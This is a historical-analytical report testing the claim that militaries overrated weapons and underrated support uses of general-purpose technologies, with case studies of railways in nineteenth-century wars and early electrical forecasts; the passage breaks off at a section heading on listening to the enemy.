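# Do Militaries Misjudge Where General-Purpose Technologies Matter for War?

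## What is a general-purpose technology, and what would it mean to misjudge one?

A general-purpose technology keeps improving, has uses across most activities, and delivers its full benefits only when other technologies and organisations change around it. Steam power, electricity and the computer appear on almost every list of such technologies. Economists introduced the term in the 1990s to explain why whole eras of growth seem to depend on a few inventions. Political scientists later adopted it to study war, because the same inventions changed how armed forces fight, move, feed themselves and find out what the enemy is doing.

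A common claim is that people have misjudged the military uses of general-purpose technologies in the same way each time. It holds that they expected spectacular weapons and gave little thought to logistics, communications and intelligence, where most of the benefit came. The claim matters now because many analysts put artificial intelligence in the same class as electricity, and armed forces are deciding which uses of it to fund. Whether the claim is true depends partly on the history and partly on what counts as a weapon, a forecast and a benefit.

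### The three criteria

Most economists start from the definition that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) gave in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*. Such a technology is pervasive, meaning that many industries use it as an input, and it has a lot of room for technical improvement. It also brings "innovational complementarities", meaning that as the technology gets better, research and development in the industries that use it becomes more productive. A complementary innovation is a further invention, skill or reorganisation without which the new technology brings little gain. Innovations in those industries can also make the technology itself more useful. For example, engineers use computers to design new chips, which then make computers useful for more things.

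A "pervasive" technology may have a wide range of users, a wide variety of uses, or both. The political scientists Ding and Dafoe (2021) distinguish these two properties in the working paper *Engines of Power*, using the screw as an example. Nearly every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things together. A computer, by contrast, stores records, calculates statistics and plays films.

The light bulb falls short of being a general-purpose technology for a different reason. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) explains that an invention like the light bulb makes output per hour grow faster only while it is spreading. Once the market is full, growth returns to its old rate, though people remain permanently richer. With a general-purpose technology, each improvement in the core technology sets off another round of adoption and invention. *The Potential for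 Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) finds suggestive evidence that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, behaves this way. A 2025 OECD review reached much the same view.

### How electricity came to the factory

The standard civilian example is the factory, and it shows why the third criterion matters. In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to each machine. The machines that needed the most power had to stand near the shaft, regardless of the order of the work. An owner could replace the steam engine with one large electric motor and keep everything else. That saved some energy, but Devine, in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), put energy at only 0.5 to 3 per cent of total production costs.

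The large gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved straight through the building. They could also stop one machine without stopping the rest. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron 2025) cites a 1930s estimate that moving materials had accounted for more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill.

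All this took decades. Practical dynamos, which generate electric current, date from the 1860s, but in 1900 electricity still supplied less than a tenth of the horsepower in American manufacturing. By 1930 it supplied almost 80 per cent. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, describe a matching pattern in manufacturing's total factor productivity, which is output after allowing for the labour and capital used. It grew by less than 1 per cent a year for more than a quarter of a century, then by an average of 6 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929.

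Damron's evidence helps to explain the wait. He collected state reports on factories in North Carolina, where 5 per cent of cotton mills used electricity in 1905 and 83 per cent did in 1926. Mills that ran on steam switched more readily than mills that had invested in water power. Corporations switched more readily than partnerships and sole owners, probably because they could raise the money. Being near a hydroelectric plant helped, but only within about 30 kilometres. Better-run mills may have electrified sooner, so Damron followed the same mills over time, and he still found that electrification raised output and productivity. The mills that waited were mostly short of cash, stuck with older equipment or too far from a power station. Their owners need not have misunderstood electricity, and an army that is slow to adopt a technology need not have misunderstood it either.

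### Why the aircraft engine and the submarine fall short

Many inventions have mattered enormously in war without meeting the criteria for a general-purpose technology. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, the journal version of their paper, grant that aircraft kept improving and combined well with other technologies. But they argue that aircraft engines have too few uses, since they do little besides move aircraft. As a rough linguistic test, they note that people speak of the electrification or computerisation of an armed force but have no equivalent word for aircraft engines.

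The submarine fits the definition less well. Ding and Dafoe describe it as a weapons platform with one other substantial use, reconnaissance, and very few civilian applications in its early decades. It also spread fast. The US Navy introduced the *Holland*, which historians generally treat as the first modern submarine, in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet. Ding and Dafoe also say submarines had limited potential for continual improvement, which looks like their weakest argument, given the later addition of nuclear propulsion and ballistic missiles. Even without that argument, the submarine's lack of varied uses is enough to exclude it.

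Aircraft are harder to classify. The economist Vernon Ruttan counted them as a general-purpose technology, but the economic historian Alexander Field surveyed the published lists and found none that included them. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey address the disagreement with two definitions. The narrower one requires a technology to have many uses, while the broader one requires only wide use across most of the economy and so includes the railway, the motor vehicle and the airplane. They prefer the broader one for building economic models and admit that the boundary is "a matter of degree". The early submarine fits neither definition because hardly anyone outside a navy wanted one.

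Whether the aircraft engine counts as a general-purpose technology matters less for military history than it seems to. Lorries, tanks and early aeroplanes all ran on internal combustion engines, which Bekar and colleagues name among the technologies that scholars have usefully studied under this concept. One can therefore drop the aircraft engine from the list and still count the aeroplane as one of several uses of the internal combustion engine, which belongs on the list.

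Calling a technology general-purpose also doesn't indicate how important it is. Field's examples are the cotton gin, which had one purpose and large consequences, and the felt-tipped pen, which has many purposes and small consequences. Because a general-purpose technology has so many uses, misjudging one means ranking those uses wrongly.

### General-purpose military transformation

In their theory, Ding and Dafoe treat the branches of an armed force the way economists treat industries, as separate users that must each work out how to use the new technology. They call this process a general-purpose military transformation and describe three features of it.

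A general-purpose technology has broad effects. A computer's ability to process large amounts of data helps with targeting, supply management and codebreaking, and its effect on military power is the sum of its contributions to all such jobs. Nuclear fission, by contrast, had essentially one military application, the nuclear weapon, although its strategic consequences were hard to foresee.

The effects of a general-purpose technology are delayed because each branch needs new equipment, new skills and often a new chain of command before the technology helps it much. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into routine use, can be slow even where the need is obvious. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, developed the transistor largely for telephony, but makers of hearing aids and computers adopted it well before the telephone industry did. Ding and Dafoe also find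 a lag of decades in military uses of electricity.

Finally, much of the gain comes indirectly, through industry. A general-purpose technology makes factories more productive, and more productive factories turn out more and better arms. The political scientist Michael Beckley analysed hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively. His analysis cannot show how much any one technology contributed.

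Given these features, Ding and Dafoe expect general-purpose technologies to widen the gap between strong and weak armed forces where the strong also have the better civilian industry. Their reason is that an armed force has to draw its engineers, equipment and technical standards from the economy around it. Other scholars, among them Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz, had suggested that commercial technologies spread quickly and so narrow the gap. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding (2024) makes a related argument about whole economies, that how widely a country adopts an invention matters more than whether it had it first. The evidence for war is one case, electricity, with the submarine as a comparison, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge its limits.

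If a technology has dozens of possible military uses, and each depends on inventions that nobody has made yet, early forecasts will miss a great deal. But the breadth of uses does not explain why forecasts would overemphasize weapons in particular. That requires a separate premise about attention, which Ding and Dafoe take from Beckley. He observes that writers on military innovation tend to focus on the most visible part of warfare, the projectile or whatever else delivers the force. Whether generals and admirals share this tendency is a separate empirical question.

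Comparing a technology's use in weapons with its other military uses also leaves out the industrial gains. A general staff could have ranked its own uses of electricity perfectly and still have overlooked what electric motors would soon do for shell factories.

### The weapons-bias claim

The weapons-bias claim is that early military forecasts of general-purpose technologies gave too much weight to weapons uses and too little to support uses. Weapons uses directly produce force on a target, and include munitions, guns and the platforms that carry them. Support uses are logistics, communications, intelligence, and aids to planning or command. Ding and Dafoe make a version of the claim about electricity, contrasting predictions of electric death rays with the searchlights, telephones and radios that armed forces actually got. They extend the claim to AI.

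The claim has three parts, and each can fail while the others hold:

- Forecasters overrated weapons uses. They expected more from them, or expected it sooner, than war bore out.
- Forecasters underrated support uses. They left them out, or mentioned them and thought them minor. Leaving out a development that later mattered is an omission, which people who score forecasts also call a false negative.
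- Armed forces themselves made the error. It was present in staff papers, professional journals and plans, and newspapers, novelists and inventors with something to sell were not its only source.

A navy might have believed in a fanciful ray gun and still have planned sensibly for the telegraph, in which case it would be guilty only of overrating weapons. Forecasters may also expect too little of everything. In the late 1940s, a US Department of Commerce survey estimated that the whole country needed about 100 mainframe computers, a huge underestimate that did not favour any particular use. Or the press may have made the mistake the claim describes while officers, who had to make the equipment work, judged it soundly. A defence ministry would then have no bad habit of its own to correct.

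Forecasts also need to be distinguished from purchases. What an armed force funded, bought or staffed first is its revealed priority, which may not match what it said it expected. Because money spent on guns can't be spent on telephones, a budget that gives too much to weapons usually gives too little to something else. Forecasts don't have this limit, since an officer can expect great things of both guns and telephones.

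### Naval fire control and the mixed uses

Some uses, mainly fire control, guidance and target-finding, combine force and information so closely that neither label fits. These mixed uses can determine whether the whole claim holds, as the example of battleships' big guns shows.

The guns of a dreadnought, the all-big-gun type of battleship that Britain launched in 1906, worked as a single system, whereas those on earlier battleships worked independently. Range finders measured the distance to the enemy, and the crew in a compartment called the transmitting station used electrical instruments to work out the range for the shells. A central director could then fire the guns together with a single trigger. This made heavy guns effective at long range, which Ding and Dafoe call the crucial advance of the dreadnought over its predecessors. By 1914 around half the British battle fleet had director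 firing, and all of it had transmitting stations.

Electrical fire control can be classed as either a weapons use or a support use of electricity. Its only purpose was to help guns hit ships, but most of its wires carried information, and a transmitting station resembles a headquarters at least as much as a gun. If fire control counts as a weapons use, then one of electricity's largest contributions to sea power before 1914 was to gunnery, and people who expected electricity to transform naval weapons were partly right. If it counts as a support use, the same facts support the weapons-bias claim.

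Historians have not settled on an answer. In his history of electronics and sea power, Arthur Hezlet put the electric firing of guns among the "minor uses" of electricity in warships, alongside lighting. Ding and Dafoe reply in their working paper that many minor improvements can add up to a transformation, and they list electric fire control under weapon systems. In their journal article, they put the electric firing of guns under power and describe centralised fire control as something that electrical communications and range finders made possible. None of these choices is unreasonable, but a historian who wants a particular verdict can get it by moving one item to a different category.

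The remedy is to record mixed uses separately and judge each case twice, counting them once as weapons and once as support. A case firmly supports the weapons-bias claim only if it does so both times.

### Four questions for each case

Steam, electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer each came with its own forecasters, budgets and wars. To compare them, one has to put the same questions to each:

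1. Who forecast what, and when? An artillery officer writing in a professional journal is evidence about armed forces, and a magazine writer picturing war forty years ahead is evidence about magazines. The date matters because a guess made before the key inventions existed deserves more leniency than one made after them.
2. What did armed forces buy, fund or staff first? This is the revealed priority, and it can contradict the speeches.
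3. What mattered most in war? The answer has to come from what happened in the fighting and behind it, with mixed uses in their own column.
4. Which parts of the claim survive? The answer may be all three parts, one or two of them, or none.

### What can go wrong with the evidence

Historians often repeat wrong predictions about weapons because they make good stories. They may quote a magazine's century-old claim that invisible currents would detonate enemy ammunition, but overlook an officer's correct remark that his corps would need more telegraph wire. A collection of famous forecasts will therefore show a bias toward weapons even if the full set of forecasts had none.

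Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor who rose to rear admiral, can look prescient or blinkered depending on which of his statements is quoted. In 1886 he predicted that every warship and fort would probably soon have a complete electrical system, with dynamos powering its lights, searchlights and motors, which is roughly what happened. In 1890 he wrote that the importance of the telegraph service to armies "can hardly be overestimated". But in 1904 he declared that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", four years after the British fleet had fitted it. Ding and Dafoe quote both his praise of the telegraph and his dismissal of radio in their working paper, but their journal article omits both quotations and still mentions death rays.

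Hindsight can also make a sound forecast look mistaken. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, observe that a general-purpose technology tends to look narrow and specialised at first. That impression is often correct. Eighteenth-century engineers initially used the steam engine only to pump water out of flooded mines, and an admiral of the time who saw no use for it in his fleet would have been right for decades. A forecast can be judged fairly only over the period it was meant to cover, and many old forecasts don't specify one.

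A technology's importance in war is hard to measure even with perfect records. Economists could detect the effect of electrification on factories because factory output can be counted and priced every year. Armed forces fight rarely and against opponents who adapt, and nobody can rerun a war without the radio to see how much it mattered. Cave and colleagues find the same problem in civilian studies, which commonly lack a suitable base case for comparison.

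The useful measure of a technology's importance in war is how much it added over the method it replaced, which historians usually have to estimate by judgement. Simply imagining the technology gone always favours support uses, because any army stops within days if its supplies do, so logistics would always rank first. Bekar and colleagues use a better test, in which people may fall back on the next best method. They suggest that semaphore and fast mail could stand in for the telephone, but that nothing could stand in for the internet. Cave and colleagues doubt that the lack of substitutes is as general as Bekar and colleagues suppose, and cite the competition between gas and electricity for the household market in the 1930s.

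When one stops counting also matters. Ding and Dafoe end a transformation when the technology has spread across a wide range of military uses. They place that point for electricity in the Second World War and credit later precision weapons to the transistor. This cutoff is defensible, but it helps the weapons-bias claim, because guided weapons also descend from nineteenth-century electrical inventions and a longer count would put them on the weapons side or in the mixed column.

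## Did armies see what railways could do for supply and movement?

Steam power reached land warfare mainly as the railway. The railway's first military advocates wrote about moving troops and hardly mentioned weapons, which makes it look like a counterexample to the weapons-bias claim. But early forecasters had much less to say about supplying those troops with food and ammunition once they reached the front.

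### Promoters and sceptics

In 1830 a British regiment travelled 34 miles on the new Liverpool and Manchester Railway in two hours, a journey that would have taken two days on foot. Three years later Friedrich Harkort, a Westphalian industrialist who had fought in the Napoleonic wars, proposed a line from Minden to Cologne and calculated how much marching it would save Prussian troops. He argued that a railway and a telegraph along the right bank of the Rhine would let Prussia get a strong force to any crossing point before the French were across. *The Rise of Rail-Power in War and Conquest* (Pratt, 1915) reports that officials called his ideas "nonsensical fancies" and doubted that railways had any practical use.

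French politicians made similar forecasts. General Lamarque told the Chamber of Deputies that railways would change military science as much as gunpowder had. Another deputy, de Bérigny, thought that a country able to rush troops to any frontier might be invincible and could spend less on its army. In 1842 a third, Marschall, predicted that the Germans would invade between Metz and Strasbourg, and that their railways would let them gather the invasion force on the Rhine in 24 hours. That same year the Saxon writer Carl Eduard Pönitz published a plan for a network covering all of Germany, so that it could fight France and Russia at once. He suggested that the troops' own horses could pull the carriages if locomotives ran short.

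Pratt was writing during the First World War for British readers worried about German railways, so he had reason to pick out forecasts that had come true, but he also recorded some that had not. A pamphlet published in Berlin in 1836 held that troops would arrive sooner by marching than by rail. Kelley's US Army staff college thesis, *Prussian Absorption of U.S. Lessons in the Military Uses of Railroads* (2022), says the pamphlet estimated that a corps would need twenty days to travel by rail a distance it could march in sixteen. In 1847 a leading German military writer argued that even the best railway could not carry 10,000 infantry sixty miles in a day, and that moving cavalry and artillery by train was impossible.

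The author of the 1836 pamphlet based his calculation on what locomotives could do at the time and assumed they would not improve. By the middle of the century, trains could move a battalion about six times as fast as it could march. He did allow that railways might be useful for carrying supplies, guns and ammunition. In the German wars of the 35 years after the pamphlet, trains instead moved troops very well and supplied them badly.

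The Prussian army was slow to take an interest. A General Staff study of 1835 concluded that paved roads should come first. Some officers feared that railways would help an invader get past the frontier fortresses, and in 1841 the war minister, Hermann von Boyen, worried that timetables would make mobilisation rigid and automatic. The staff officer Helmuth von Moltke disagreed. He joined the board of the Berlin–Hamburg Railway in 1841, put his savings into it and published a guide to choosing railway routes in 1843. Geographical Imaginations' *War and distance* quotes his later remark that Prussia preferred building railways to building fortresses, and his estimate that one more line across the country would save two days in gathering an army. Moltke became chief of the General Staff in 1857, and the staff issued its first policy letter on large troop movements by rail in 1858, a quarter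 of a century after Harkort's proposal.

### The first troop trains

Armies had started using trains before they had worked out how to do so. In 1846 Prussia sent a corps of more than 12,000 men to Cracow by rail, and in 1849 a Russian corps of 30,000 travelled from Poland to Moravia to join the Austrians. Pratt gives enough detail about several later movements to compare them with marching:

| Movement | Men | Time by rail | Estimated time on foot |
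|---|---|---|---|
| Austria to the Silesian frontier, 1850 | 75,000 | 26 days | About the same |
| Austria, Cracow to Hradish, 1851 | 14,500 | 2 days | 15 days |
| France, Paris to the Mediterranean or the Sardinian frontier, 1859 | 76,000 | About 10 days | 60 days |
| Austria, Vienna to Lombardy, 1859 | 20,000 | 14 days | About 63 days |

Austria's 1850 movement covered only about 150 miles. The Austrians had single-track lines, too few staff and carriages, bad weather and no regulations for moving troops. Prussia mobilised against Austria in the same year and did worse. Its staff had made no detailed plans for the trains, so units lost their equipment and battalions shuttled between stations without food. Kelley says the Austrian deployment went smoothly by comparison and convinced the Prussians that railways were worth the trouble. Pratt's figures make "smoothly" hard to accept, although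 people at the time were impressed that 75,000 men could be moved by rail at all.

The war of 1859, in which France and Sardinia fought Austria in northern Italy, was the first in which railways played a conspicuous part. French railways carried 604,000 men and 129,000 horses in 86 days. At Montebello the Austrians watched trains unload reinforcements and go back for more. Food arrived much less reliably. On 25 June, the day after their victory at Solferino, French troops had nothing to eat except mouldy biscuit, and they could not pursue the Austrians across the river Mincio. On the Austrian side, supplies piled up at the stations because nobody could forward them. Prussia had the same problem with supply in its next two wars.

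### The railhead problem

A railhead is the last station that supply trains can reach. There, soldiers had to unload the goods and send them on in horse-drawn wagons. General William Sherman, who commanded Union armies in the American Civil War, estimated that an army relying on wagons could not operate more than a hundred miles from its base, because the horse teams would eat their entire loads on the round trip. A railway moved the base forward, but only as far as the track ran, and supplies could go on only as fast as men unloaded the trains.

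Prussia's war with Austria in 1866 shows the difference between moving an army and feeding one. In his *Memorandum on a Possible War between Prussia and Austria*, written that April, Moltke looked to railways to offset Prussia's smaller numbers. Prussia had five lines to the frontier, while Austria had one into Bohemia. He expected to concentrate his forces in 25 days and Austria to need 45. Between 16 May and 5 June, trains carried 197,000 men and 55,000 horses to their assembly areas.

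Then the supply system failed. No organisation had the job of unloading trains at the far end. Contractors kept shipping goods and the railway companies kept forwarding them, whether or not anyone could receive them. Hermann von Wartensleben, the officer who understood the whole system, left Berlin with Moltke's headquarters, and after that the commission meant to direct the railways could not direct them. The three invading armies had two main roads between them, and combat units had priority on both. Each corps of about 30,000 men had a supply battalion of only 292. Berlin bakeries sent bread to the frontier, where it rotted, and by Kelley's account 18,000 tons of provisions went to waste in seven weeks. The troops requisitioned what they could from farms that the Austrians had already stripped.

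Kelley suggests that hunger helps explain why the Prussians did not pursue the beaten Austrians after the decisive battle of Königgrätz on 3 July. The evidence is thin and comes mainly from an American officer's remark in 1889 that many of the soldiers had gone without food. They had also marched and fought all day.

Moltke tried to fix the system before the war with France in 1870. He enlarged each supply battalion to 1,664 men, and a new inspector-general took charge of communications. The staff rehearsed the deployment repeatedly and cut it from 32 days to 20, but the rehearsals did not include moving supplies. When war came, 1,200 trains carried 350,000 men to the frontier between 24 July and 3 August. Marschall's 1842 guess was close on the place of the invasion but far too optimistic about the 24 hours.

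The supply trains followed and soon blocked the lines along the left bank of the Rhine as far back as Cologne and Frankfurt. On 5 September, 2,322 loaded wagons stood on five lines with 26 days' food for the Second Army. Road vehicles were also wearing out. The First Army began the war with 2,000, and by 17 October its inspector-general had twenty left.

The French had the same trouble, but worse. Their railway companies moved 300,000 men in nineteen days, not far short of what the Germans managed, but the army had no organisation to match. At Metz, officers refused to unload wagons because they had no orders about where the troops were going. The commissary there telegraphed Paris for a million rations while thousands of unopened wagons filled the station. The Germans eventually captured about 16,000 French wagons at Metz and elsewhere. The two countries had similar trains, but the Germans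 did better because they had organised their deployment more thoroughly, though neither side had organised supply that thoroughly.

### Van Creveld's argument and the replies

Michael Howard, the best-known English-language historian of the Franco-Prussian War, saw railways as central to Prussian success, and *The Franco-Prussian War* (2009) follows him in crediting them with a key role in both mobilisation and logistics. In *Supplying War* (1977), the military historian Martin van Creveld accepted their role in mobilisation but disputed their role in logistics. HGW Davie's *Supplying War*, an essay for the book's fortieth anniversary, summarises his argument that until the First World War armies lived mostly off the land they marched through, despite the railways, and could feed themselves as long as they kept moving.

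The opening weeks of the 1870 war fit this account well. The supply columns fell so far behind that they played no part in the first battles. The harvest was in, and the Second Army's route from Metz towards Paris had about 100,000 tons of flour along it, far more than the army needed. Ammunition resupply hardly mattered either. Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"* cites van Creveld's figures for ammunition used in the whole war, 56 rounds per infantryman and 199 per gun, and notes that the army had set out with more than that.

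Much of Kelley's account of 1866 and 1870 comes from van Creveld, so the two are not independent sources. Pratt, who wrote six decades before van Creveld, is a separate source. He admired railways but still called the supposed perfection of German rail transport in 1870 "merely one of the fictions of history".

The military historian John Lynn replied that van Creveld had made a good point but overstated it. He objected in particular that van Creveld had left out the American experience, which probably distorted his conclusions. The omission is serious because Civil War armies fought in thinly populated country with bad roads, where they often could not live off the land, and the federal government came to run 2,105 miles of railway for military use. Sherman's advance on Atlanta in 1864 depended on one railway line from the north, and he took the city by cutting the railways that supplied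 its defenders.

Van Creveld's own rule also implies that railways should matter once an army stops, and they did at the siege of Paris. From September 1870 about 200,000 Germans surrounded the city, and its defenders had already stripped the countryside. French fortresses and demolished tunnels kept the railway from reaching the besiegers until 22 November. Moltke had to send thousands of soldiers to gather the harvest. He ordered up his heavy siege guns on 9 September but couldn't bring them and their shells forward without a railway, and they did not open fire until 5 January. During the siege, trains from Germany met barely half of the army's needs.

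Van Creveld seems right about the mobile war of August 1870, but much less right about sieges or war in empty country. His argument is also limited in time, because by 1914 armies needed a constant flow of shells and spare parts that no countryside could provide, and this tied them to their railways. Horses still had to carry supplies over most of the ground beyond the railhead until armies had enough motor lorries.

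### Guns on rails

Proposals to use the railway as a weapon came late. Pratt found no suggestion of an armoured train before 1859, when William Bridges Adams, a British railway engineer, proposed mounting heavy guns on trucks to defend the coast against a French invasion. Adams complained that people had treated the railway "merely as a vehicle of transport", nearly the opposite of the complaint behind the weapons-bias claim. Army officers repeated his idea in newspapers and lectures for the next thirty years. One proposed a circular railway for armoured gun trucks, fifteen miles from the centre of London.

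These proposals led to few purchases. In 1862 the American War Department sent an armoured car with a cannon to Herman Haupt, who ran military railways in Virginia. He called it an elephant and left it in a siding, though he found bullet-proof cabs for locomotive crews indispensable. French engineers armoured four gun trucks during the siege of Paris and used them in action four times. In Britain, the trial of a gun on an armoured truck in 1894 depended on a volunteer artillery unit and a railway company that helped pay for it.

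### Answers to the four questions

Most early forecasters were civilians, including industrialists, deputies and pamphleteers. Starting in the early 1830s, when the continent had almost no railways to learn from, they predicted that railways would move troops quickly. Officers were divided, and the Prussian staff doubted the railway's value for about two decades.

The armies' actions also showed that their priority was movement. They wrote regulations for troop trains, set up railway staffs and practised deployments, but spent very little on railway guns. They gave supply less of everything than they gave movement. The Prussian railway repair units of 1866, for example, had about 130 men each, with four wagons for their tools.

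Railways also mattered more for movement than for supply in the European wars up to 1871, judging by how well armies could have managed with the next best method. Armies could forage tolerably well in a rich country in August, but the Prussians would have needed about three times as long to assemble in 1866 if they had marched. The ranking is less clear in America, because Sherman had no good substitute for his rail supply line.

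The weapons-bias claim fits this case poorly. Nobody seems to have thought of armoured trains in the 1830s, so nobody overrated them. Prussian officers underrated a support use, but because they expected too little of railways in general, not because weapons distracted them. Counting mixed uses twice makes no difference, as there were hardly any.

Part of the claim could still hold if troop movement were grouped with weapons instead of support. This report counts it as logistics, but the trains were delivering fighting strength. Pratt observes that the early debates dealt almost entirely with moving large bodies of men. Moltke's planners had similar priorities, putting combat troops on the first trains and the supply columns on the last. At least some people had already noticed the supply problem. Van Creveld, in *When demigods rode rails* (2023, online edition), describes a French veteran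 who argued in 1816 that Napoleon failed above all because he neglected his lines of communication.

For troop movement, forecasters largely foresaw what railways could do but missed their lasting limits. Sceptics had looked for limits in the locomotive, which engineers soon improved. The limits that lasted were at the end of the line, where armies had to unload the wagons and find enough horses to haul the loads onward.

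## Did forecasters expect electric weapons and get electric communications?

Ding and Dafoe built their version of the weapons-bias claim on electricity, which fits the claim much better than the railway does. Magazines and inventors promised ray and electric-shock weapons, but armed forces got telephones, searchlights and wireless sets. It is less clear whether officers made the same mistake.

### Rays, shocks and exploding ammunition

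The earliest forecast that Ding and Dafoe collect is an 1889 item in the trade journal *Electrical Review* about engines that would deliver electric shocks "of infinite variety" on the battlefield. In 1891 another trade journal, *Western Electrician*, reported that the inventor of the Gatling gun expected a powerful electrical weapon to bring peace to the world, because it could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. According to an 1896 prediction, electric rays would have "revolutionary effects on the art of modern warfare". In 1911 E. I. La Baueme predicted in *Technical World* magazine that in the war of 1950 invisible currents would set off the enemy's ammunition, waves of electricity would burn everything in their path for hundreds of miles, and guns would be as obsolete as the bow and arrow.

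Nobody built a working ray. The historian Carolyn Marvin, whom Ding and Dafoe quote, concluded that the real developments in electrical warfare came mostly in communications and that the destructive weapons were largely fantasy. Her book, *When Old Technologies Were New*, is a study of electric communication. Her comparison covers only communications and destructive weapons, so it leaves out electric light and most of naval gunnery.

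Ding and Dafoe attribute the forecasts to experts and popular commentators. However, the experts they quote are inventors and the trade press, who had devices and magazines to sell, and none of these forecasts comes from a serving officer or a military journal. Some forecasts credited to inventors may not have been theirs. *Electricity in War*, an 1896 newspaper article, describes vague stories that circulated during a quarrel between Britain and the United States about the engines of destruction Thomas Edison would build for his country. Edison himself called war insanity.

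Some civilians also had sensible views of electricity's military uses. In 1890 the mayor of Kansas City told a convention of electric light companies that warships already used electricity for many tasks, including aiming and firing guns, lighting the sights, discharging torpedoes and flashing messages against the clouds. In 1898 an American electrical expert thought that a flagship might soon be able to communicate without a wire with a vessel miles out at sea. Ding and Dafoe chose their examples to illustrate a point, and a few vivid predictions cannot show how common such predictions were.

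### What officers expected

The fullest early forecast by a serving officer is Lieutenant Bradley Fiske's *Electricity In Warfare*, a lecture to the Franklin Institute published in 1886. It does not mention ray weapons, but it discusses weapons first and at greatest length.

Fiske began with mines, which people then called torpedoes. In the 1840s Samuel Colt, the revolver manufacturer, had blown up old ships by electricity, and Congress had voted him $17,000 to continue. Combatants then used electrical mines in both the Crimean War and the American Civil War. Fiske explained that a mechanical mine sank any ship that struck it, friend or enemy, while an electrical mine exploded only if men on shore or on a ship sent a strong current through its fuse. In the arrangement he preferred, a ship that bumped the mine closed a circuit that sent a signal to shore. If the ship was friendly, the operators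 had already disconnected the firing battery, and the signal only showed that the mine worked.

Fiske's boldest weapons forecast was a torpedo that its operators could steer by electricity. English trials had shown that a moving ship could dodge the Whitehead torpedo, which nobody could control once it was running. Fiske thought an electrical torpedo carrying 50 pounds of explosive at 20 knots could cover 500 yards in about 45 seconds while staying pointed at its target. Electrical torpedoes had so far reached only 11 knots, but he saw no theoretical obstacle to reaching 20. Steered torpedoes came eventually, but submarines in the First World War sank ships with uncontrolled ones, so Fiske had overrated the steered torpedo and somewhat underrated the uncontrolled kind.

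Fiske then described military telegraphy, which he called "a second use of electricity in warfare", including wagons that carried miles of wire on reels and trained men who could lay it quickly. After the British victory at Tel-el-Kebir in Egypt in 1882, the news reached Queen Victoria and her reply came back within forty-five minutes. The second half of the lecture, in Scientific American Supplement's *Electricity In Warfare Continued*, covers field telephones, instruments for tracking an approaching ship, searchlights and night signals made with numbered lamps. Fiske wanted four searchlights on each side of a ship. He expected electric motors to handle the guns, and described how an officer in a protected tower could fire a whole broadside at once by electricity. He also discussed a rifle with an electric trigger, but admitted that it was not yet practical and that needing a battery to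 fire a cartridge was a serious drawback.

Navies already had or soon bought all of these devices except the steered torpedo and the rifle. The worst omission from Fiske's published lecture was intercepting and reading enemy messages, which became one of the most valuable uses of electrical communication in 1914–18.

In 1892, the ordnance engineer C. D. Parkhurst wrote in the *Journal of the United States Artillery* that probably nobody in the Civil War had an imagination elastic enough to foresee how far electricity would reach. Ding and Dafoe quote this as evidence that even expert observers could not foresee electricity's military uses, and add that this was still so twenty years after the dynamo. But Parkhurst was writing about the early 1860s, before the first practical dynamo. Ding and Dafoe's working paper also quotes his statement, omitted from their published article, that electricity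 in the Civil War "was only a means of communication". He forgot the mines, but his point that people of the 1860s knew the telegraph and failed to imagine electricity's other uses is nearly the reverse of the weapons-bias claim.

Other officers valued the support uses. Lieutenant Harry George of the US Navy told American electrical engineers in 1902 that the military advantages of electricity aboard ship had "long been recognized". In George (1902), *Electricity in the Navy*, he listed the incandescent lamp and the searchlight first among them, and older installations had provided nothing else. Shortly before the First World War, Scriven wrote in *The Transmission of Military Information* that perhaps no branch of the military art offered a "wider field for development" than the service of intelligence, and that nobody could yet measure the future value of military lines of information.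 Scriven belonged to the US Army's Signal Corps, which handled messages, so he may not have spoken for the rest of the army.

### The uses that came

The dates below come mainly from Ding and Dafoe and from Fiske's lecture. Searchlights and fire control are in the mixed class because they helped gunners find or hit targets, though searchlights also had other uses.

| Use | Class | First military use | Routine use |
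|---|---|---|---|
| Electrically fired mines | Weapons | Crimean War, 1853–56 | Russia had a mine school by 1877 |
| Field telegraph | Support | 1850s and 1860s | Prussian army by 1870 |
| Searchlights | Mixed | Siege of Paris, 1870–71 | Every fort in New York harbour by 1898 |
| Electric gun firing and fire control | Mixed | British navy, early 1870s | About half the British battle fleet had director firing by 1914 |
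| Telephones | Support | By the mid-1880s | US government bought 1,300 military sets in 1905 |
| Wireless at sea | Support | British fleet, 1900 | Patchy British global network by 1914 |
| Wireless in aircraft | Support | 1916–18 | German air force by 1938 |

Navies adopted electricity piecemeal. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Electrical Division Aboard Ship* records that before 1883 American warships had batteries for call bells and small hand generators for firing mines and guns. These uses needed little power. The USS *Trenton* got the first electric lighting plant in 1883, and the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for guns, agreed to pay half the labour and material costs of fitting steam pipes to its dynamo engine.

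Ding and Dafoe use the dates for wireless and gun firing to show how slowly electricity spread. The gun-firing dates are poor evidence of this, because Ding and Dafoe treat the induction motor of 1886 as the invention that made electric firing possible, yet date the British navy's first electric firing to the early 1870s. For armies, they count the electric-powered minigun of the 1950s, a very different device. The wireless dates are more reliable. The physicist Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet had wireless sets twelve years later, and both sides used wireless in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05.

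In that war, wireless helped decide the battle of Tsushima. Naval Gazing's *Signalling Part 2* describes how a Japanese auxiliary cruiser found the Russian fleet by spotting a hospital ship's lights and signalled the fleet's position to Admiral Togo, who won the battle. The Russians had jammed Japanese transmissions in 1904, which Ding and Dafoe count as the first electronic warfare.

### Listening to the enemy

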